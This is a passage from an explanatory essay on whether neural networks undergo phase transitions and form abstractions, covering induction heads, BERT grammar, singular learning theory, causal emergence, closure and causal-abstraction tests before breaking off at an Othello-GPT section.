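Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it. One-layer transformers normally form no induction heads, because the mechanism needs two attention layers, and they showed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that each head could also match on the previous token, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier than usual. Removing individual heads from small trained models showed that induction heads supplied much of the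 in-context learning, and almost all of it in models with only attention layers.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar pattern on an artificial task, where the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, those heads had contributed to the network's predictions, so both the network's method and its performance had changed.

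The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no results from removing heads in their main series of models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In the largest model, they found induction heads that also matched words across languages or followed simple patterns, which makes a broader role for these heads plausible. But several other useful circuits could have formed at the same time as induction heads, for example if the models had just learned to combine attention layers.

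#### Does the change sharpen with size?

Olsson and colleagues call the change a phase change and compare it with melting ice. Unlike most such claims, theirs covers a wide range of model sizes, but it is hard to test because they saved the larger models only each time the number of training steps doubled. For models with up to 16 layers, this gives measurements at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these falls inside the window. A change that took a thousandth of the window would therefore look the same as one that took most of it.

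The small models were saved much more often, but each model was trained only once, and all the models that used a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. There is therefore no ensemble from which to calculate a susceptibility or a Binder cumulant. The final in-context learning score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The height of the jump alone can't distinguish a first-order transition from a crossover, because a constant jump would be compatible with the first and curves that coincide would suggest the second.

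The horizontal axis is also a problem, because each step added both training and new data, as in Lubana and colleagues' experiments. Lavie and colleagues' work on the copying step is closer to what a physicist would want, because it varies the amount of data and compares equilibrium states. It makes a phase transition in a real induction head more plausible, but Olsson and colleagues' bump would look much the same without a phase transition.

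### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words. In "the old dog slept", for example, "old" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "slept". The researchers used the attention patterns to guess which word each word depends on, and measured how often the guess was right.

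They also tested the network's grammar through its outputs, using BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one acceptable sentence in each. The network gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Three runs with different seeds followed this order, and the changes still appeared with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

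To test whether the attention structure mattered, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the network attended strongly to grammatically connected words. In other runs, they rewarded such attention or applied the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests, and a lower loss is better.

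| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

When the structure was suppressed, the networks' grammar did not suddenly improve. This is much better evidence than the order of events, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues go too far when they call the structure necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed networks still scored 67%, keeping about 70% of the normal networks' margin over guessing. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discouraged the network from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence, which could hurt its grammar whether or not it needed an internal parse. Encouraging the structure made the loss much worse and left the BLiMP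 score unchanged.

Brief suppression gave networks a small advantage, which stopped being significant after longer training. This advantage is harder to explain if the structure is simply good for the network. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the structure competes with another strategy, which suppressed networks began to use at around step 6,000. Networks did worst when the researchers removed the penalty while the networks were starting to use that strategy.

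None of this tests for a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use that term interchangeably with "breakthrough" and "emergence", and they locate a break by finding the time $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $f$ is a score and $\Delta$ is a fixed interval. This is the point where the curve accelerates most. Every S-shaped curve has one, however gentle its slope, so the formula can date a change but can't classify it. The networks were also all the same size. For the purposes of finite-size scaling, this is a steep curve at one size, although the intervention makes it a good deal more informative than most steep curves.

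Krakauer and colleagues treat what appears to be this study as a candidate for emergence through scaling, because a new internal structure accompanied the fall in loss. That structure is a good reason to take the study seriously, but the experiment varied training time and the penalty, so it provides no evidence about scaling.

### Why might learning happen in steps?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a mathematical reason to expect a network to switch between kinds of solution. It describes a Bayesian posterior over the network's parameters, given $n$ training examples. A phase in this theory is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

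$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n .$$

$L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures effective complexity.

The volume of parameter space in which the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. If the loss rises as $w^2$ when a single parameter $w$ moves away from its best value, the range of $w$ that keeps the loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the parameter contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the loss rises only as $w^4$, the parameter contributes 1/4, and if the parameter has no effect, it contributes nothing. A network with millions of parameters may have a small $\lambda$, because many changes to its parameters leave its outputs the same.

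The formula for $F$ follows from this volume. With $n$ examples, the posterior gives little weight to parameters whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum. The remaining volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the region's total weight is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives $nL + \lambda\ln n$.

Suppose a network can reach a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$, or a complex one with a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 50$. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are about 1,046 and 1,361, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the simple solution. With 100,000 examples they are about 10,058 and 9,576, and the complex one wins. The preference changes where

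$$0.01\,n = 45\ln n,$$

which is near $n = 48{,}600$. The switch is also fast. About 500 extra examples, or 1% of the total, take the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 10 to 1 against it.

### Is the switch a phase transition?

In this example, $n$ is both the control parameter and the size of the system, but finite-size scaling requires the two to be separate. The switch happens at one finite value of $n$. As $n$ goes to infinity, the system moves far past the switch, and the state with the lower loss is always favored. So the measurement can't be repeated at a second size to test whether the switch sharpens.

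The apparent jump comes from approximating the full free energy by the lower of the two regions' free energies, which produces a kink where they cross. The posterior includes both regions, so its full free energy is $-\ln(e^{-F_1}+e^{-F_2})$, which is smooth for the same reason that a finite magnet's is. By the standards of statistical mechanics, the switch is a steep but smooth change at a finite size.

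One can turn the switch between two solutions into a genuine phase transition by also varying the gap between their losses. Suppose a researcher varies this gap by changing the data, and repeats the experiment with an increasing number of examples, $n$. The switch then takes place over a range of gaps whose width shrinks as $1/n$. In the limit of infinite $n$, the preferred solution changes abruptly when the gap passes through zero. This is a first-order transition with $n$ as the system size and the data distribution as the control parameter.

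We could also make the network larger. If both complexities grow tenfold, to 50 and 500, and the losses stay the same, the switch moves to about 599,000 examples. It still spans about 500 examples, so its relative width falls from 1% to 0.08%. A family of networks that behaved like this would pass the first finite-size test, as the binary perceptron does. But the free-energy formula is derived by letting $n$ grow while the network stays fixed, and it might not hold when both grow together.

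### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network compresses six input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one input is non-zero at a time, so the network can store more than two inputs in its two numbers with little interference.

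The weights of each input form an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The network represents five of the six inputs in the pentagon solution and all six in the hexagon solution. The hexagon fixes three more numbers than the pentagon, the two coordinates of the extra arrow and one offset. Each adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher for the hexagon.

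| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The simple formula predicts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. When Chen, Lau and colleagues also accounted for the prior, which favours smaller weights and therefore the pentagon, the prediction rose to 601. They sampled networks from the posterior using ten datasets for each value of $n$, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a success for the theory, but the size of the correction shows that the terms it usually ignores can matter a lot when data are scarce.

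The switch is also less abrupt than the word "jump" suggests. By the same calculation, the odds favor the pentagon 10 to 1 at about 470 examples and the hexagon 10 to 1 at about 730. The width of that range is more than 40% of the critical value. The main experiments confirm where the switch occurs, but they used one small network, so they didn't test whether it would be sharper in a larger one.

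Chen, Lau and colleagues then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, usually starting near a square. In some runs, the loss stayed level, dropped, and levelled off again. The plateaus matched known polygon solutions, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose with each drop in the loss. The same kinds of solution therefore appear in the posterior and in ordinary training, and both tend to move from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones.

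But the switches in the posterior and in training don't match. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon over the pentagon, but Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon. A barrier that training rarely crosses may separate the two. The researchers state that a switch in the posterior need not produce one in training.

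"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every switch during training has a counterpart in the posterior. Of the eight switches observed, the paper's analysis suggests a counterpart for six and is inconclusive for the other two. Those two counterparts would occur at very small $n$, where the result depends on small errors in $\lambda$ or in the neglected terms. Even if the hypothesis is right, the Bayesian counterpart of an abrupt event in training might be only a steep change at a finite size.

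### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the same idea to transformers. They couldn't calculate $\lambda$ exactly, so they estimated it throughout training by randomly varying the parameters near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. The estimate is low when many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

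They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages. The network first learned which token tends to follow which, then common phrases of several tokens. It then formed heads that copy information from the previous token, followed by induction heads. In-context learning improved as the induction heads formed.

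A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It began by giving the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and then specialised in the kinds of input it had seen during training. Training with other seeds produced similar stages in both settings.

The sequence makes the induction bump easier to interpret. The parts formed one after another, with the copying heads in place before the induction heads that rely on them, so what looked like a single improvement took several steps. It also helps that the boundaries mostly matched changes in the model's language behavior and attention heads, even though the measure that found them uses no information about either.

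The link with the theory is looser. Strictly, $\lambda$ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimated $\lambda$ also fell during some stages. In the simplest version of the theory, the posterior switches to a better solution at some sample size only if that solution is more complex. If both $L$ and $\lambda$ are lower, the new solution should have been preferable all along. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that other terms in the free energy may matter and that nobody yet understands the general connection between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

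Hoogland and colleagues again studied one size of network for each task, which limits their result as evidence of a phase transition. The stage boundaries are also pauses in a smoothed curve, and a smooth process can have such pauses. They expect the changes to become more gradual in larger models. They did not test this, but if true, it would count against a phase transition with model size.

### Weights at the double-descent peak

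Guth and Ménard's unpublished work on double descent starts with network size rather than training time. The test loss typically peaks when a network is just large enough to fit all its training examples.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that linear and polynomial regression can show double descent too, so the curve alone is no evidence of emergence. The point is stronger than it first appears, because in linear regression the peak can be a true singularity. Suppose one fits $d$ coefficients to $n$ noisy examples with random, bell-curve inputs. If $d$ is well below $n$, noise adds an average error on new examples of

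$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, this is about $1\sigma^2$ for 500 coefficients, $9\sigma^2$ for 900 and $110\sigma^2$ for 990. As $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with their ratio fixed, the error diverges when the ratio reaches 1. A linear model has no hidden units to reorganise, and it still produces a singular curve. Adding a fixed penalty on large coefficients removes the divergence and leaves a smooth hump, much as a fixed magnetic field turns the magnet's transition into a crossover.

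Guth and Ménard's result is more interesting because it concerns the weights. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the spectrum of the weights changes from exponential to scale-free at the peak. The spectrum lists how much the weights vary in each independent direction, from largest to smallest. In an exponential spectrum, each value might be half the one before, so the tenth value would be 1/512 of the first. In a scale-free spectrum, the values follow a power law, and the tenth value might be a tenth of the first. The network would then use many more directions to represent its inputs.

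Krakauer and colleagues regard this as apparent evidence of emergence through a phase transition. But a spectrum can change gradually from one shape to the other, and the two shapes can be hard to tell apart over a limited number of directions. To test for a transition, researchers would have to repeat the measurement with training sets of several sizes, using the ratio of network size to data as the control parameter. They would then check whether the spectrum changes over a narrower range of ratios as the network and the training set both grow.

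## What is abstraction in the scientific sense, and how can it be tested?

An abstraction in a neural network is a coarse-grained variable that the network itself uses and that screens off lower-level detail for some range of behaviour. Most parts of this definition come from older sciences, and fluid dynamics illustrates how they fit together.

### Predicting a flow without tracking molecules

Engineers predict how water flows through a pipe using its density, pressure and velocity at each point. These quantities come from coarse-graining the molecular details. The velocity at a point, for example, is the average velocity of all the molecules in a small volume around it. A vast number of molecular arrangements give the same average, so the average doesn't determine the arrangement.

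Any average is a coarse-graining, and most averages are useless. Density, pressure and velocity are useful because equations connect them to one another. If $\rho$ is the density and $u$ the velocity, then

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\rho u),$$

which means that the density in a small region rises only if more fluid flows in than out. With similar equations for velocity and pressure, this makes up an effective theory. Molecular details enter only through a few constants, such as viscosity. Water and honey obey the same equations with different viscosities.

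The effective theory works because its variables screen off the molecules. If $X$ is the detailed state and $Z$ the coarse-grained one, screening off means that

$$P(\text{future of } Z \mid Z, X) = P(\text{future of } Z \mid Z).$$

Once one knows $Z$, learning $X$ as well does not improve the prediction. This holds only for some questions and over some range. Knowing a fluid's density and velocity is not enough to predict where a particular molecule will end up. The fluid equations also fail in spaces about as small as the distance a molecule travels between collisions, roughly 70 nanometres in air at sea level. A claim of screening off therefore has to state which predictions it covers and the range over which it holds.

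McKenzie distinguishes effective theories, which represent a real system accurately at a particular scale, from toy models, which keep only the minimum needed to produce an effect. The solvable networks with proven phase transitions are toy models, whereas a few variables that predicted the behaviour of a particular trained language model would be an effective theory.

Near a continuous phase transition, the renormalisation group shows which details matter little at large scales. For a magnet on a square grid, physicists can divide the spins into three-by-three blocks and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of the nine do. They then work out which couplings between the new spins would produce the same large-scale behaviour, and repeat the process. Some couplings get weaker at every step. One that halves each time falls below a thousandth of its original strength after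 ten steps, so an effective theory can leave it out. A few others, such as the distance from the critical temperature, grow and have to stay in. Two materials that differ only in the shrinking couplings have the same large-scale theory, which is why very different systems can share critical exponents.

### A variable that the network itself uses

The later layers of a neural network compute from what its earlier layers produce, so it makes sense to ask whether they use a particular variable. Nothing in water uses its density in this way.

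Suppose a network labels photographs as day or night, and two of its units, B and C, are both active exactly when the photograph is bright. Only B connects to later layers. An observer could predict every label from C alone, but forcing C to the opposite value would not change any label. C therefore describes the network's behaviour briefly and accurately but has no effect on it.

Researchers often look for variables with a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe would do equally well on B and C. Its success shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

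The same caution applies to order parameters. Bi and colleagues measured how concentrated a network's activations are. This measure may distinguish two phases, but they did not test whether any later computation depends on that concentration.

### A chain with an exact large-scale theory

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. In one example with four states, a chain in state 1, 2 or 3 has a 1/3 probability of being in each of those three states at the next step. A chain in state 4 always stays there.

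If states 1 to 3 form group A and state 4 forms group B, the large-scale rules are that A stays A and B stays B. These rules are exact, even though the detailed chain is partly random. They also meet Carroll and Parola's condition, because running the chain and then grouping gives the same answer as grouping first and then applying the rules.

Other groupings fail, such as putting states 1 and 2 in one group and states 3 and 4 in another. From state 3, the chain moves to the other group with probability 2/3, but from state 4 it never does. The probability of switching groups therefore depends on the exact state, not just the group.

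### Effective information

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a coarse-grained description can have stronger causal relationships than the detailed one, and called this causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) explains it with examples, including this four-state chain, which also appears in the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023).

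The measure is effective information. One sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often, lets it run for one step, and measures how much the starting state reveals about the result. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, and $q_j$ is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all starting states, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}.$$

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

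In the detailed chain, setting each state a quarter of the time makes every next state equally likely, so each $q_j$ is 1/4. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3 contributes $\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/4} \approx 0.415$ bits, and starting from state 4 contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits. The average is

$$EI = \frac{3\times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

In the grouped chain, each group leads to itself with certainty and each $q_j$ is 1/2. Both starting groups contribute $\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the chain shows causal emergence of about 0.19 bits.

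Hoel compares the grouping to a code for a noisy communication channel. A sender could try to send two bits per step using the four states, but the receiver could not tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. With the two groups, the sender sends only one bit per step, but without errors. The difference in effective information between the detailed and grouped chains grows if more states are interchangeable. If 99 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the detailed chain has only 0.08 bits of effective information, while the grouped chain still has 1 bit.

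Causal emergence does not require randomness, so it can occur in neural networks, whose calculations are usually deterministic once the input is fixed. If states 1, 2 and 3 all led to state 1 with certainty, effective information would again be 0.81 bits before grouping and 1 bit after, because three different causes would have the same effect. In Hoel's example of six connected deterministic logic gates, grouping raises effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

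### Does the gain come from the interventions?

The comparison between 0.81 and 1 has a weakness, because the two numbers come from different sets of interventions. The interventions on the detailed chain set each state a quarter of the time, so the chain starts in group A three-quarters of the time. The interventions on the grouped chain start it in A only half the time. Hoel defines an intervention on a group as an average over its members, so the grouped interventions set states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time.

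Under those same interventions, the detailed chain also has 1 bit of information. If we start the grouped chain in A three-quarters of the time, its information falls to 0.81 bits. When the interventions match, the two descriptions give the same amount of information. No grouping can do better than this, because discarding detail can never increase the information that a starting state gives about the result.

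Hoel lists Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, and separately the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among the critics of the uniform distribution. He had already pointed out in 2016 that choosing a scale changes the interventions, and he regards this as the explanation of causal emergence rather than a flaw in it. He also suggested that a system may naturally receive a regular pattern of inputs, in which case it could have a natural scale. That reply is fair, but it supports measuring the real inputs instead of assuming uniform ones at every scale.

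Uniform interventions have the advantage that, as in a randomised trial, the result doesn't depend on how often each state happens to occur. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) still uses them for this reason, and applies effective information to a machine-learning model that forecasts air quality. But uniform interventions can be very unrealistic in a neural network. A layer of 100 on-or-off units has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, and real inputs would never produce most of them.

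### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces effective information with two quantities that he finds in many measures of causation. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect without that cause. In the grouped chain, starting in A is fully sufficient and fully necessary for ending in A. In the detailed chain, starting in state 1, 2 or 3 gives the same one-third probability of ending in state 2.

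For whole systems, Hoel also uses two related quantities based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Determinism is high when each starting state leads to a predictable result, and specificity is high when different starting states lead to different results. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. He then groups the states step by step and records the gain at each step. For the four-state chain, this gives:

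| Grouping | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The earlier theory selected only the scale with the most effective information. The new one includes every scale that adds to the score, and Hoel uses "emergent complexity" to mean how evenly the gains are spread across scales. However, applying it requires choosing a path through the possible groupings, and a large system has too many to search.

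Hoel still recommends uniform interventions at each scale, but reports that the gains do not depend on them. The four-state chain, for example, still shows a gain if we set states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time. The detailed chain then scores 0.5, and the grouped chain, with matching interventions, scores 1.

The reason for this gain is less impressive. A little algebra shows that the score equals

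$$\frac{\text{information from the starting state about the next state}}{\log_2 n}.$$

Both descriptions transmit 1 bit, but we divide by 2 for the detailed chain, which has four states, and by 1 for the grouped chain, which has two. With matching interventions, the whole gain comes from this division. The gain shows that the grouped chain has more reliable rules, but grouping adds no information about the future.

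Hoel illustrates the difference with a case that the old measure missed. Eight states form two groups of four, and the chain moves at random within its group. Effective information is 1 bit before and after grouping, so there is no emergence under the old theory. Because the groups are equal in size, uniform interventions on the states are also uniform on the groups, which removes the source of the earlier gain. The new score still rises from 0.33 to 1 after grouping.

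Other researchers use "causal emergence" to mean the information that a large-scale variable gives about its own future, minus the information that each part gives about that future. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, point out that this measure can miss emergence in large systems because it subtracts information shared by several parts more than once. Their corrected version adds some of the shared information back. This could matter for neural networks, where many units often carry overlapping information.

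### Closure and predictive states

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from a computer program. If a program sets `c = a + b`, the value of `c` depends on `a` and `b` but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They look for large-scale processes in nature that are self-contained in the same way, and they call these processes closed.

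A large-scale process $Z$ is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does:

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. This is screening off again, except that we can now use the whole history of $Z$. With the bad grouping of states 3 and 4, the history helps if the chain has ever been in the other group, because an observer who has seen this knows that the chain cannot be in state 4. But if the chain has been in {3, 4} from the start, the observer can't be certain which of the two states it is in, so this grouping is still not closed.

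Rosas and colleagues link closure to computation through predictive states, which they call causal states. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. In the four-state chain, all histories that end in state 1, 2 or 3 give the same future probabilities, and histories that end in state 4 give different ones. The detailed chain therefore has exactly two predictive states, which match groups A and B, so the grouping can be found without proposing it in advance.

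One can build predictive states for any large-scale process from its own history or from the history of the detailed process beneath it. Rosas and colleagues call the large-scale process causally closed if the two sets of states match, because every difference that affects its future is then visible at its own level. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure. For variables computed from the present state alone, closure also implies that grouping the detailed predictive states gives the large-scale ones. One can then derive the effective theory by simplifying the detailed theory, without starting again from data.

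Many groupings can be closed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that putting every state into a single group satisfies conditions of this kind but gives no information about the system. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing predictive states, and class the single group as trivial because it has only one. They treat the groupings {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {1, 2, 3}, {4} as the same computation because both have the same two predictive states, but Causal Emergence 2.0 credits the step between them separately.

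Hoel objects that closure only identifies valid descriptions and does not measure what they contribute. This is true, but a test of abstraction most needs to identify valid descriptions, and closure does this without requiring anyone to decide how to reward descriptions with fewer states.

Rosas and colleagues also apply closure to a simple neural network. A Hopfield network stores patterns, and its neurons switch on and off until their activity resembles one of them. If $p_i^\mu$ is the value (1 or −1) of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$, and $X_i$ is its present value, the overlap with that pattern is

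$$Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i .$$

With the standard formula for the connections, the input to neuron $j$ is $\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$. In a network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns, the five overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for the next state. Two very different patterns of activity with the same five overlaps give the same probabilities for all later states. The network uses the overlaps in a strong sense, because its neurons respond to nothing else, even though no single neuron contains an overlap.

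An order parameter is not always closed, meaning that its current value may not be enough to predict how it will change. It can be closed in the mean-field magnet, because each spin responds only to the total magnetisation. If the spins respond only to their neighbours, two magnets with the same magnetisation can have different clusters of aligned spins, and their magnetisations can then change differently. A variable that distinguishes two phases may therefore be a poor basis for an effective theory.

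Closure is harder to apply to a modern network. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that predictive states are difficult to estimate in large systems. A network that learned from examples also probably won't satisfy closure exactly, so researchers would have to decide how large an error to accept. However, researchers can record every activation in a network, which they cannot do in a brain, and closure supports conclusions about cause and effect only if they can observe the whole system.

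### Causal abstraction in neural networks

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more practical test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They propose a simple algorithm the network might be following, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first calculates $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. A researcher suspects that a certain group of activations holds $S$. The test goes as follows:

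1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record those activations. In the algorithm, $S$ is 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, where $S$ would be 3, but replace the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same change to the algorithm, by setting $S$ to 9 and leaving $z$ at 3. It gives 12.
4. Check whether the network also gives 12.

If the network still gives 6, it isn't using those activations to represent $S$. If it gives 15, they probably carry the whole sum or all three inputs. A probe could not distinguish these cases, because it might read $S$ correctly in all of them. The researcher repeats this test with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network and the algorithm agree.

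In general, let $\tau$ be the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network, running it and then applying $\tau$ gives the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it. This is Carroll and Parola's condition with interventions added. The four-state chain also passes this test. Whether one puts it in state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is in group A, as the large-scale rule requires.

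A variable can be spread across many units. Geiger and colleagues later developed a method that rotates the activations, making each new axis a weighted combination of many units. The method then swaps values along only some of these axes. They train the rotation so that the network matches the algorithm as often as possible.

### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the rotation, which is an added restriction on the map $\tau$. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test would reveal nothing about the network.

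The addition network shows how this can happen. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are single digits, and an early layer produces a different pattern of activations for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. A researcher could write a codebook that labels each pattern with its values of $x+y$ and $z$. To set $x+y$ to 9 while $z$ stays at 3, the researcher looks up the pattern for an input such as 4, 5 and 3 and puts it into the layer. The network then outputs 12, as the algorithm requires.

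But another codebook would do the same for $y+z$, and a third for $x+z$. All three algorithms would pass even at a layer where the network had not yet added anything, because the codebooks do the addition and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in practice. With sufficiently flexible maps, they got perfect agreement between an algorithm for a language task and randomly initialized language models that could not do the task.

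Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of activations. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in activation space. A linear map cannot look up 1,000 arbitrary entries, so its success is more informative. But the hypothesis may be wrong for some variables. For example, transformers that have grokked modular addition place numbers around a circle. A linear map can recover the two coordinates of a point on that circle, but not the number itself.

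One could instead allow any map and penalise complicated ones. Carroll and Parola propose measuring the length of the shortest program for a coarse-graining, which would heavily penalise a codebook. The difficulty is deciding how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to do this without the linear restriction.

Two checks can help, though neither is conclusive. Researchers can apply the same kind of map to an untrained network of the same design. If the map succeeds there too, its success doesn't depend on what the network has learned. They can also fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, which rules out a simple lookup table. A powerful map could still learn to add and succeed on new inputs, so this check works best with a limit on the map's complexity.

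Causal abstraction can still be useful despite the theorem, but the claim "this network follows this algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies which maps are allowed. Liu and Zhang similarly define emergence in general relative to a chosen coarse-graining and a chosen property that the coarse-graining should improve.

### Four tests of abstraction

An abstraction should compress the activations it summarises, so its variables and the map that produces them should both be much simpler than the activations. A single variable that depends on a million-entry codebook is not a short description. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, who found that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" can describe a language model's mechanisms faithfully. If that is right, no short effective theory covers the whole model, though one might still cover a narrow range of its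 behaviour.

If we know an abstraction's variables, the remaining activations should add little to predictions of what the network does. Suppose the variables alone predict 90% of a network's answers and all the activations predict 99%. The variables then leave out detail that matters for about 9% of the answers. A stricter test replaces the remaining activations with those from another input that gives the variables the same values, and checks that the answer stays the same. The researcher should state the range of inputs and the acceptable error beforehand.

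If a network uses a variable causally, changing that variable should change the network's later computation in the way the effective theory predicts. A change in the output is not enough, because large artificial changes to activations can disrupt a network in many ways. The new values should therefore be ones the network produces on real inputs, such as values copied from another run. An equally large change in an unrelated direction is a useful comparison.

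**Success on new cases.** The map and the effective theory should keep working on inputs that the researcher did not use to find them, preferably inputs of a different kind. For the addition network, one could fit the map on digits from 0 to 4 and test it on digits from 5 to 9. The network may do badly on the new inputs, but this does not count against the effective theory if the theory predicts the errors. For instance, if the network treats every sum above 20 as 20, a good effective theory should predict that the network will output 20 for 9 + 8 + 7.

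## Do trained networks form abstractions and use them?

Some trained networks form abstractions and use them, at least in small artificial worlds. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, whose activations encode the state of a game board it was never shown. When researchers edit this encoding, the network's moves change to fit the edited board. For most other networks the evidence is only correlational, and some networks that predict almost perfectly seem to lack the simple variables a person would use.

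### A board the network never saw

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, and a single move can change many of them.

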